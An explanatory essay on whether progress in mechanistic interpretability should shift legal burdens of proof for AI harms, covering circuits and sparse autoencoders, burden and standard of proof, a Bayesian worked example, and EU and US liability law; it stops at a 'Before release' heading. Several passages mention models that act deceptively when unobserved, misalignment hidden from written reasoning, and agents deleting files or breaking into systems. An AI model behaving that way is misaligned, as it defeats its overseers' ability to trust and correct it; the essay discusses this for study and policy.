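# Should progress in interpretability shift the burden of proof about what AI models do?

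## How a language model produces an output, and how researchers look inside

Mechanistic interpretability, or interpretability for short, is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by its internal computations. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce more text. For years, even the companies that built these models could show what a model did on a test but could say very little about how it produced its answers. That is changing, though unevenly, and it matters outside the laboratory because regulators, courts and customers ask questions about AI models that have to be answered with evidence. The burden of proof is the set of rules on who must provide that evidence and who loses if it is missing.

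Two of those questions come up throughout the subject. People usually ask "Is this model safe to use?" before release. The answer has to cover every input the model might receive, nearly all of which nobody has written yet, so it has to extrapolate from the inputs people have tried. People ask "What caused this failure?" after something has gone wrong, and the answer concerns one output that one model produced from one input, which ideally was logged. Good evidence on one question can be nearly useless on the other. A failure rate of one in a million helps a hospital decide whether to buy a system, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient received the wrong dose. Conversely, discovering that the model misread a unit in that patient's notes may completely explain the wrong dose without showing how many other mistakes the model will make.

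### One prompt, from input to output

Suppose a user asks Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a standard test case in interpretability research. Meta has published this model for anyone to download. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, about eight billion numbers (hence "8B") that determine how the model processes any input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over a huge body of text until the model predicts the next piece of text well, and further training turns the model into an assistant. The weights then stay fixed, so the model uses the same eight billion numbers whether it is answering the Dallas question, writing a sonnet or responding to a tax query.

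Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the position where the answer will go can draw on "Dallas" and "capital". The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, using a large collection of simple units known as neurons. Both parts add their results to the running list instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum, which in simplified notation is

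h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ, and A(ℓ) and M(ℓ) are what that layer's attention and MLP parts contribute. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They depend on the input, so changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" changes the activations but not the weights.

At the final position, the model turns its last activations into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a probability of 96.5% for "Austin". A program then draws one token from these probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. It runs the whole calculation again for each new token until it draws one that marks the end. If the program draws in strict proportion to the probabilities, roughly one run in thirty will begin with something other than "Austin",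 even with the same weights and question. Operators can switch the randomness off, but they often leave it on. This makes failures harder to explain afterwards, because part of the reason the model wrote one word rather than another may be a random number.

Many current models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The program samples these tokens like any others and feeds them back as input for the tokens that follow, so the model can write down an intermediate result such as "Texas" and use it later. But the model can also answer "Austin" to the Dallas question without writing that step. Whatever connects Dallas to Texas then has to happen in the activations, during a single pass through the layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reasoning the model does "in its head", as opposed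 to out loud.

### Why having the numbers is not having an explanation

Anyone with a suitable computer can download Llama's weights and record every activation for the Dallas question. A reader could use a complete printout to redo the arithmetic and arrive at 96.5%, but would still not know whether the model reached Austin by first identifying Texas or had memorised a sentence that pairs Dallas with Austin. An explanation has to show which of the billions of operations mattered and what they represent. It should also let the reader predict, without running the model, how it would answer a slightly different question.

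Ordinary software is easier to explain than a language model because people wrote it. A food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function there. Dario Amodei (2025), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* and contrasts it with language models, which contain "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Nobody chose those numbers one by one, because developers decide how a model learns without deciding in detail what it learns.

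The obvious next step is to study the network one neuron at a time, which partly works. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and *Zoom In* (2020) takes its examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. They found neurons that respond to curves and others that respond to dog heads. They also found one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they say explicitly that it isn't detecting some subtle feature these share. Such "polysemantic" neurons make a network's wiring hard to read, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are in effect 25 connections to disentangle. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis, since polysemantic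 neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

The cat-and-car example is now in dispute. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, Olah's co-author and now a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that a neuron in the same network responds to both cars and cats because it detects a V shape common to the two, and that networks may be more legible than the field had supposed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes enthusiasm for the argument but also notes that Chris Potts of Stanford University objected that it is little more than a hunch. Researchers can still disagree about what one type of neuron in InceptionV1 responds to, even though the network is old and its every number has been available throughout.

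### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

If single neurons are the wrong unit, a better one may be the feature, a direction or pattern in activations that researchers associate with a concept. A "Texas" feature would be a combination of many neurons whose activity rises when the text is about Texas. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that turning the feature up or down change how the model handles Texas.

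Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that converts the activations at one point in a model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where h is the original activations, ĥ the reconstruction, z the list, and λ sets how strongly training pushes the entries of z towards zero.

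A circuit is the part of the model's calculation that matters for a particular output. Its nodes are features, neurons or larger components, and its connections show how one influences the next. In outline, the Dallas circuit goes from "Dallas" to "Texas", then combines "Texas" with "capital" to give "Austin".

That outline has some real evidence behind it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, and then intervened: they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features they had found with a matching question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". They also reported that a shortcut runs alongside the two-step route. In Llama, Arora and colleagues set various groups of neurons to zero and watched the probabilities move:

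| Neurons set to zero | What happens to the next word |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| The "Dallas Texas" group | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| The "capital city" group | "Texas" 93.4% |

So the Texas step does matter in Llama. But "Austin" remains the most likely answer when the "Dallas Texas" group is silenced. This result is equally consistent with a shortcut like the one in Haiku and with a group that missed some of the relevant neurons. We can't tell from the numbers alone what this kind of intervention can establish.

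Tracing a circuit in a large model also requires much approximation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLP parts with a more readable stand-in, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. On a small 18-layer model, their best stand-in picked the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts, after they had removed the easiest ones. For any single prompt, they can add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the mechanisms that produce them may still differ. The resulting graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so they prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. With these tools, Lindsey and colleagues got what they considered satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

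People did much of this work by hand, but automation is improving quickly. Arora and colleagues automated the grouping and labelling of neurons. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that recovered the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. These are about the easiest test cases one could choose, because the middle step is known and the answer depends on one token. Most circuit methods still explain one token at a time, whereas a failure that an investigator cares about, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files after an hour's work, may unfold over many thousands of tokens.

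### How the field got here

Researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before language models worked well. According to Barez and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that units in a small network could encode recognisable features of concepts. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus produced pictures of what the layers of an image network respond to, from edges up to complex patterns. A year later, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks or line length. Much of the work between 2016 and 2019 was probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not whether the model uses it.

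*Zoom In* introduced the field's current vocabulary of features and circuits in 2020, and Anthropic extended the research to language models the following year. Superposition slowed progress for a while. By mid-2024, sparse autoencoders were working on commercial models, and Anthropic had used them to extract more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The circuit-tracing papers followed in March 2025.

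Amodei wrote his essay after those results and set a public target that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to an MRI scan, a check-up that would reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as vulnerabilities to misuse. He was more cautious about when a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" would exist, betting on within five to ten years. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, since it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. His target mostly concerns the forward-looking question, because a scan before release is meant to find problems that have not yet hurt anyone.

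Since then two of the leading teams have turned away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced this change at Google DeepMind in December 2025, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar one at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The Anthropic team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. This includes catching misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) that does not appear in the model's written reasoning, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey gives two reasons that bear directly on proof: newer models can do more of their problem-solving without writing it down, and real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, have created a demand for forensic investigation of past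 behaviour.

According to the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, researchers can extract interpretable features, find circuits for particular tasks and make targeted changes to behaviour. But they have split into six research programmes with different aims, from quick practical safeguards to complete understanding, and their methods often use incompatible measures of success. Many behaviours remain unexplained, the tools tend to work less well on unfamiliar inputs, and the finer-grained ones are hard to apply to the largest models. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure this. Barez and colleagues worry most about false confidence, as when a team examines part of a model, finds no circuit for deception and declares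 the model safe. They also point out that much of this work assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, which is largely untested.

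## What a burden of proof is

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The burden of production is a lighter duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question.

The burden of persuasion can decide a case by itself, as it did at one stage of *Schaffer v. Weast*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2005. Brian Schaffer's parents thought their school district's plan for their son, who had learning disabilities, was inadequate, so they sent him to a private school and sought reimbursement from the district. The administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents carried the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the district carried the burden, the administrative judge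 reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because U.S. law normally places it on whoever asks for relief. It also noted that very few cases are this evenly balanced.

The burden of production is easier to meet. Section 110 of the California Evidence Code (2025) defines it as the duty to introduce evidence "sufficient to avoid a ruling against him on the issue". The two burdens can fall on different people. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* gives the example of a murder trial. A defendant who claims self-defence has to offer some evidence of it, but once he has, the prosecution must persuade the court that it wasn't self-defence.

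Prakken and Sartor also describe a "tactical burden", which falls on whichever party would probably lose if no more evidence came in. If the prosecution finds a convincing witness, the defence will probably lose unless it responds, although no rule requires it to. The tactical burden can pass back and forth many times during a trial while the burden of persuasion stays where it was. A striking interpretability finding could likewise shift the tactical burden to a developer, putting it under pressure to respond without any change in the law.

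The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be. American civil courts usually require a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and some serious civil matters require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Legal Probabilism* illustrates the difference with the case of O.J. Simpson, whom a criminal court acquitted of murder and a civil court later held liable for the same killing. Some theorists express the standards as probabilities, such as 50% for the civil standard and 90% or 95% for the criminal one, but judges have been reluctant to define reasonable doubt at all.

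A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as proved until the other side rebuts it. Usually, someone must first establish a simpler fact to trigger it. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the opponent normally has to produce evidence against the presumed fact, but the burden of persuasion doesn't move. The California Evidence Code's *Section 600-607* (2009) also includes a stronger type that shifts the burden of persuasion. US patent law uses the stronger type for some manufacturing processes, because an outsider often can't see how a rival made a product. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes something similar for disputes over AI training data, because the developer controls the records.

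A duty to disclose differs from all of these because it requires a party to hand over information but doesn't determine who has to convince the court or how strong the evidence must be. But disclosure can be an alternative to moving a burden. The Schaffers' best argument was that the school district had most of the relevant knowledge. The Supreme Court answered that parents already had the right to examine the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation of their child.

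That answer assumes that people can get the evidence and understand it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes claimants who need evidence to obtain disclosure but can only get that evidence through disclosure. A claimant who does obtain a model's weights and activations still needs someone who can interpret them.

### Four ways to shift the burden

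Suppose the hospital patient who received the wrong dose because a model misread a unit now sues the developer, and says the model has a hidden fault that makes it confuse units. "Shifting the burden of proof to the developer" could mean any of four changes:

| Change | Effect on the dosing case |
|---|---|
| Move the burden of production | The developer must offer some evidence that the model is sound or lose the point. Once it does, the patient still has to persuade the court. |
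| Move the burden of persuasion | The developer loses if the court can't tell whether the model has the fault. |
| Lower the standard of proof | The patient still has to prove the fault, but to a lower level than "more likely than not". |
| Create a presumption | Once the patient proves a simpler fact, such as that the model wrote the wrong unit, the court treats the fault as proved until the developer rebuts it. |

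These changes can have very different effects. Until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1994, the US Department of Labor used a "true doubt" rule for miners' and dockworkers' benefits claims. As Justice O'Connor explained, the claimant won under this rule when the evidence was evenly balanced. The rule moved only the burden of persuasion, so it made no difference to a claimant with a clearly weak case. Recent European reforms rely more on presumptions, which, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), move parts of the burden to developers and the businesses that deploy AI.

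### Why the cost of mistakes sets the standard

A stricter standard for finding someone liable lets off more guilty defendants but holds fewer innocent ones liable. Choosing a standard therefore requires comparing how bad each mistake is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual calculation for criminal trials, and the same calculation works for any decision of this kind.

Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, given the evidence. Someone who accepts the hypothesis is wrong with probability 1 − p, and we can call the cost of that mistake A. Someone who rejects it is wrong with probability p, at cost R. Accepting therefore has the lower expected cost when

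(1 − p) × A < p × R

Now let r = R/A, the cost of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis divided by the cost of wrongly accepting it. Dividing both sides by A gives 1 − p < pr, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + r)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 50%, as in an ordinary lawsuit. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, r is 1/9 and the threshold for conviction is 90%.

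For a release decision, the hypothesis might be that a model is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as holding back a safe one, r is 9, and a regulator should hold the model back whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

So people who seem to disagree about who should carry the burden of persuasion may actually disagree about the standard of proof. Requiring a regulator to show at least a 10% chance of danger is almost the same as requiring a developer to show at least a 90% chance of safety. If everyone accepts the same probability, the two rules give different answers only when the chance of danger is exactly 10%.

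High stakes alone don't justify a lower threshold for blocking a model. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, points out that multiplying the consequences on both sides by the same number leaves the balance unchanged. Someone who argues for caution because AI could do enormous harm also has to consider how much people would lose if a safe and useful model weren't released. Kaplow compares this to medicine, where it would be absurd to choose surgery because a patient is more than 50% likely to have a disease, without asking how much surgery would help a sick patient or harm a healthy one.

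The formula fits decisions about release better than lawsuits about past harm. Kaplow explains that a regulator deciding whether to grant a license weighs the harm a refusal would prevent against the benefits it would block, and the best threshold may be far from 50%. But a lawsuit can't prevent an injury that has already happened. On Kaplow's account, it mainly affects what other people do next, because the prospect of liability discourages harmful conduct and the risk of mistaken liability discourages useful conduct too. So even if a 1% threshold is right for holding back a model, a court shouldn't necessarily make a developer pay damages on a 1% chance of fault.

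### A worked example

We can use invented numbers for the dosing case to show how a burden, a standard and a test interact. Suppose 10% of models like this one have the hidden fault, and an interpretability test flags 80% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the fault and the test catches 80 of them. It also raises 90 false alarms among the 900 sound models. So 80 of the 170 alarms are genuine, and a model that sets one off has about a 47% chance of being faulty. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 have the fault, or about 2.4%.

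Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer more quickly. The odds of a fault before the test are 1 to 9. An alarm is eight times as likely from a faulty model as from a sound one, so the odds after an alarm are 8 to 9, a probability of 47%.

The alarm has made the fault nearly five times as likely, but a patient who has no other evidence and has to show that a fault is more likely than not will lose. Moving the burden of persuasion to the developer wouldn't help, because the model is still 53% likely to be sound, so the developer can meet the same standard. The alarm would probably satisfy the burden of production, though, which would at least get the patient a hearing.

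Now suppose researchers improve the test while the law stays the same:

| Faults caught | False alarms | Chance of fault after an alarm | Chance of fault after a clean result | Who wins on the alarm if the patient carries the burden? | Who wins if the developer carries it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% | Developer | Developer |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% | Developer | Patient |
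| 95% | 2% | 84% | 0.6% | Patient | Patient |

Who carries the burden of persuasion matters only in the middle row, where the evidence is exactly balanced. With the best test, the patient wins regardless of who carries it.

That test would also help a developer seeking approval for a model. Suppose a regulator holds back any model with more than a 1% chance of having the fault. A clean result on the original test leaves a 2.4% chance, which is too high, but a clean result on the best test lowers it to 0.6%. Better evidence can therefore help claimants in court and developers before release, even if the burden of proof doesn't change.

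Real cases are unlikely to have such convenient numbers. The result depends heavily on how common the fault is. If only 1% of models had it, an alarm from the best test would raise the probability that a model has the fault to just 32%. To measure how often the test catches a fault, researchers also need a supply of models known to have it, which may not exist if the fault is rare or well hidden. When nobody can agree on a probability, a court is more likely to be unable to decide, and the burden of persuasion then matters much more than it does in the table. The Supreme Court's remark that very few cases are evenly balanced may not hold for disputes about the insides of AI models.

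Some people would also object to deciding the case on a probability at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known puzzle in which a bus hits a colour-blind woman, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. Most people don't think she should win on that figure, although it is well above 50%. One proposed explanation is that the evidence is suspiciously incomplete, and she should have looked for more. The alarm in the dosing case is better evidence than the share of buses, because it comes from examining the model that made the mistake. But the starting figure of 10% is much like the bus statistic, and even an 84% chance that the model has the fault wouldn't settle whether the fault caused this dose.

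### Should developers have to show that their models are safe?

In 2023, people working on AI safety argued about who should carry the burden of proof before a model's release. Specialist teams had begun testing models for dangerous abilities, and some thought a company should be free to release a model as long as the testers found nothing wrong. That puts the burden on the testers and treats every model as safe by default. Others wanted developers to give a government body positive evidence of safety to review, much as a drug company must before selling a new drug.

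The worked example suggests that the default matters because tests miss some faulty models. A test that catches 80% of them gives the other 20% a clean result, and under the first approach all of those would go on sale. Testers with little time or limited access would miss more, so a developer might benefit from making testing difficult. If the developer has to make the case for safety, poor testing counts against the developer.

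*Affirmative safety* (2024) develops the second approach into a proposal for regulating high-risk AI. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that they stay below it. The paper points to industries that already put the burden on the manufacturer. For example, nuclear reactor manufacturers must show that core damage in their designs is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's limits for AI, which are only illustrative, range from 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of human control.

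Developers could draw on evidence about a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. For the internal evidence, the paper suggests testing the developer's own tools. Testers would take models that behave identically on certain inputs, though some of the models would disobey instructions if they inferred that nobody was paying attention. The developer would then have to identify the deceptive models from their internals alone. The paper judged that mechanistic interpretability had not, at the time, produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

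The comparison with nuclear power is a better argument for putting the burden on developers than for setting such demanding limits. Engineers can estimate the risk of core damage partly from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a language model. In the worked example, if the fault were certain to cause a catastrophe, it would take seven clean results in a row on the original test to lower the risk from 10% to below 1 in 100,000. That assumes the results are independent, which they probably wouldn't be, since a fault that escapes a test once is likely to escape it again.

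This was close to the main objection in 2023. Critics said that requiring developers to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt would amount to a ban on AI development, because nobody could say what such a proof would look like. Supporters agreed that they had no settled answer. They suggested one possibility was interpretability strong enough to give a nearly complete understanding of how a model makes decisions, which researchers still don't have. Another suggestion was to speak of a "burden of evidence", which a developer might meet by reporting how much effort it had put into attacking its own model without finding a problem. In legal terms, that is closer to a burden of production, which makes the developer produce evidence but leaves open how much is enough.

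Others worried about the comparison with drugs. Critics have faulted the US Food and Drug Administration both for keeping useful medicines from patients, including a Covid vaccine that Britain approved sooner, and for approving an Alzheimer's drug too readily. Some preferred aviation as a model, since few people complain that planes are too safe. The reply was that excessive caution in aviation mostly costs money, whereas delaying a useful drug can lead to deaths, and that AI regulators would face the same dilemma as drug regulators. In the formula, a greater loss from holding back a safe model means a smaller r and a higher threshold for blocking a model. Strict rules could also add to that loss by holding up a careful developer while a less careful one elsewhere goes ahead.

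I think the objection that the rule would be a ban is strongest if developers can't release a model at all without proving it safe. But failing to prove safety could have milder consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that further testing would show dangerous capabilities. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking. Both companies treated inconclusive evidence as a reason for more protection, and still released the models.

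But these companies were applying their own rules. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under such frameworks the developer selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. So even if the developer carries the burden of persuasion, it only has to persuade itself.

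## Who carries the burden today

Most rules that would require developers to show that a model is safe before release are still proposals. Rules on liability for harm are further along. In both Europe and the United States, an injured person normally has to prove that something was wrong and that it caused the injury, but the EU is about to make this much easier when the product is an AI system.

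### Harm in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. Under it, manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and software counts as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from "after 9 December"). A model launched earlier stays under the 1985 rules unless a later change is so substantial that the law treats the result as a new product.

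A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. So it may be enough for the patient in the dosing case to show that a model used in hospitals misreads units. The patient doesn't have to find a hidden fault in the model's weights. But under Article 10's ordinary rule, the claimant has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The patient would have to show, for example, that the wrong dose came from the model and not from a nurse's typing error.

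Under Article 9, once claimants have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. Plausibility is a much lower bar than proof, which should help claimants who need some evidence before they can get more. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets. It can also require a party to present evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the raw evidence is billions of numbers.

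The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, go a little further. According to recital 42 in the text published by the Council of the EU, a defendant may have to create new documents "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". That would cover a summary of logs or test results. It is much less clear that a court could order a developer to run a new experiment on its model, and most interpretability evidence has to be produced by such experiments.

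If the claimant still can't prove everything, Article 10 contains several presumptions, all of which the developer can rebut:

| What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How it might apply to the dosing case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't disclose the evidence it has to disclose | Defect | The developer withholds the model's logs |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The system lacks logging that the law requires |
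| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The model wrote grams where the notes had milligrams |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | The model confuses units, and the patient has the symptoms of an overdose |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The patient can't work out why the model misread the notes |

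The third row is less certain than it looks. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A developer would probably argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes, and that it had instructed the hospital to check every dose.

The last row matters most for AI. Recital 48 in the Council of the EU's text lists machine learning among the technologies that can make a case too complex to prove in the usual way. One of its examples is a claimant who would have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" to prove a causal link. The claimant has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it, or explain which features of the system cause them. After that, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the damage. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them, so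 courts will decide how much weight to give the example.

"Likely" is meant to be an easier standard to meet than the usual national one, which, according to the recital, often requires a high degree of probability. In German civil courts, for instance, the judge must ordinarily be practically certain. In the worked example, an alarm from the best test meant an 84% chance of a fault. That might not meet the ordinary German standard, but it would be hard to deny that a fault was likely. The original test's 47% is harder to classify because the directive doesn't define "likely" numerically.

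The EU's legislators wanted to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof", and the claimant still has to make a case first. National procedure then determines what the developer has to prove in response. In Germany, a party that wants to rebut a legal presumption normally has to prove the opposite. If German courts apply that rule here, a patient who shows that a defect is likely will win unless the developer can prove there wasn't one, so inconclusive evidence about the model will count against the developer. The patient would then benefit from both a lower standard of proof and the stronger type of presumption, despite the legislators' aim of avoiding a reversal.

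Developers also have a defence that seems suited to a technology nobody fully understands. Under Article 11, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The developer carries the burden of persuasion on this from the start. Under the recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company can't excuse itself by showing that its own staff hadn't read the relevant research. The period over which knowledge is judged can also last as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control. A company that runs a model on its own servers arguably keeps control until it retires the model, and new methods for finding defects may appear in the meantime.

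The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and discovering a defect is easier than explaining it. If a test on a few hundred patients' notes would have exposed the unit errors, it doesn't matter that nobody could have traced them to a circuit in the model.

### Different rules in different countries

All this depends on national governments, because member states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. A survey published in the summer by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).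 Five days before the deadline, Austria still had no government bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A claimant generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while. Judges should still interpret that law in line with the new rules where they can.

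The national versions differ, too. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to trigger. The directive may not allow this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or looser than its own. It does let countries depart from the state-of-knowledge defence. Finland plans to keep excluding it, while Germany keeps it for everything except certain genetic engineering products. A developer might therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Germany, if a model injured someone because of a defect that nobody could have discovered beforehand.

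The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't for professional use. Only harm to natural persons counts, so a company can't rely on the directive if an AI agent deletes its files. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring system can't rely on it either, unless the rejection leads to one of the listed kinds of damage.

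### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped in some of those cases. It concerned claims based on fault, in which the claimant has to show that someone failed to take proper care, and would have applied to any damage that national law recognised.

Suppose an employer feeds a hiring system data that is irrelevant to the job, and the system rejects a qualified applicant. The applicant may be able to prove that the employer was careless and that the system rejected them, but whether the carelessness led to the rejection depends on how the model used the data. Under Article 4 of the proposal, a court would have presumed this link if the carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The applicant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, and the employer could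 have rebutted the presumption. For systems outside the EU's high-risk categories, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The proposal would also have allowed people to seek evidence about high-risk systems before they sued.

The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Recent incidents with AI agents have revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back.

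### Harm in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states, and its ordinary rules still largely apply to AI. A claimant who alleges negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it. In a product liability claim, the claimant usually has to show that the product was defective. In both cases, the claimant normally also has to prove, to the usual civil standard, that the breach or defect caused the injury.

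Courts have sometimes moved part of the burden of proof to manufacturers. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that most of the relevant evidence was technical and that the manufacturer knew it best. People now make the same argument about AI developers, but even in *Barker* the claimant had to prove causation first.

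A lawsuit over a chatbot illustrates what claimants have to prove. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son's suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

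Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that the company's design choices had made ChatGPT dangerous to him. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that Adam had risk factors before he used the chatbot, that he had breached its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him many times to seek help.

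In both cases, the dispute over causation is mainly about what the conversations did to a vulnerable person. The claims also target the companies' decisions, such as which safeguards to build. A family can pursue such a claim without showing which activations produced a particular reply. The model's internals would matter more if a claimant blamed a specific hidden fault, or if a developer argued that the reply came from something outside its control.

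A California law, AB 316, has ruled out one version of that argument. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove causation, and the company can still offer evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether someone else was partly at fault. In the dosing case, the developer could still argue that the hospital's scanning software had garbled the unit before it reached the model.

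Some members of Congress want to go further. Representative Lori Trahan hopes the CLAIM Act will make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A draft of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It seems aimed at cases in which a model breaks into the systems of a company that never chose to use it. Much would depend on whether the action was "unintended". A developer may say that the user asked for the break-in, while the victim says the model went beyond its instructions, and someone will have to prove who is right.

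### Before release

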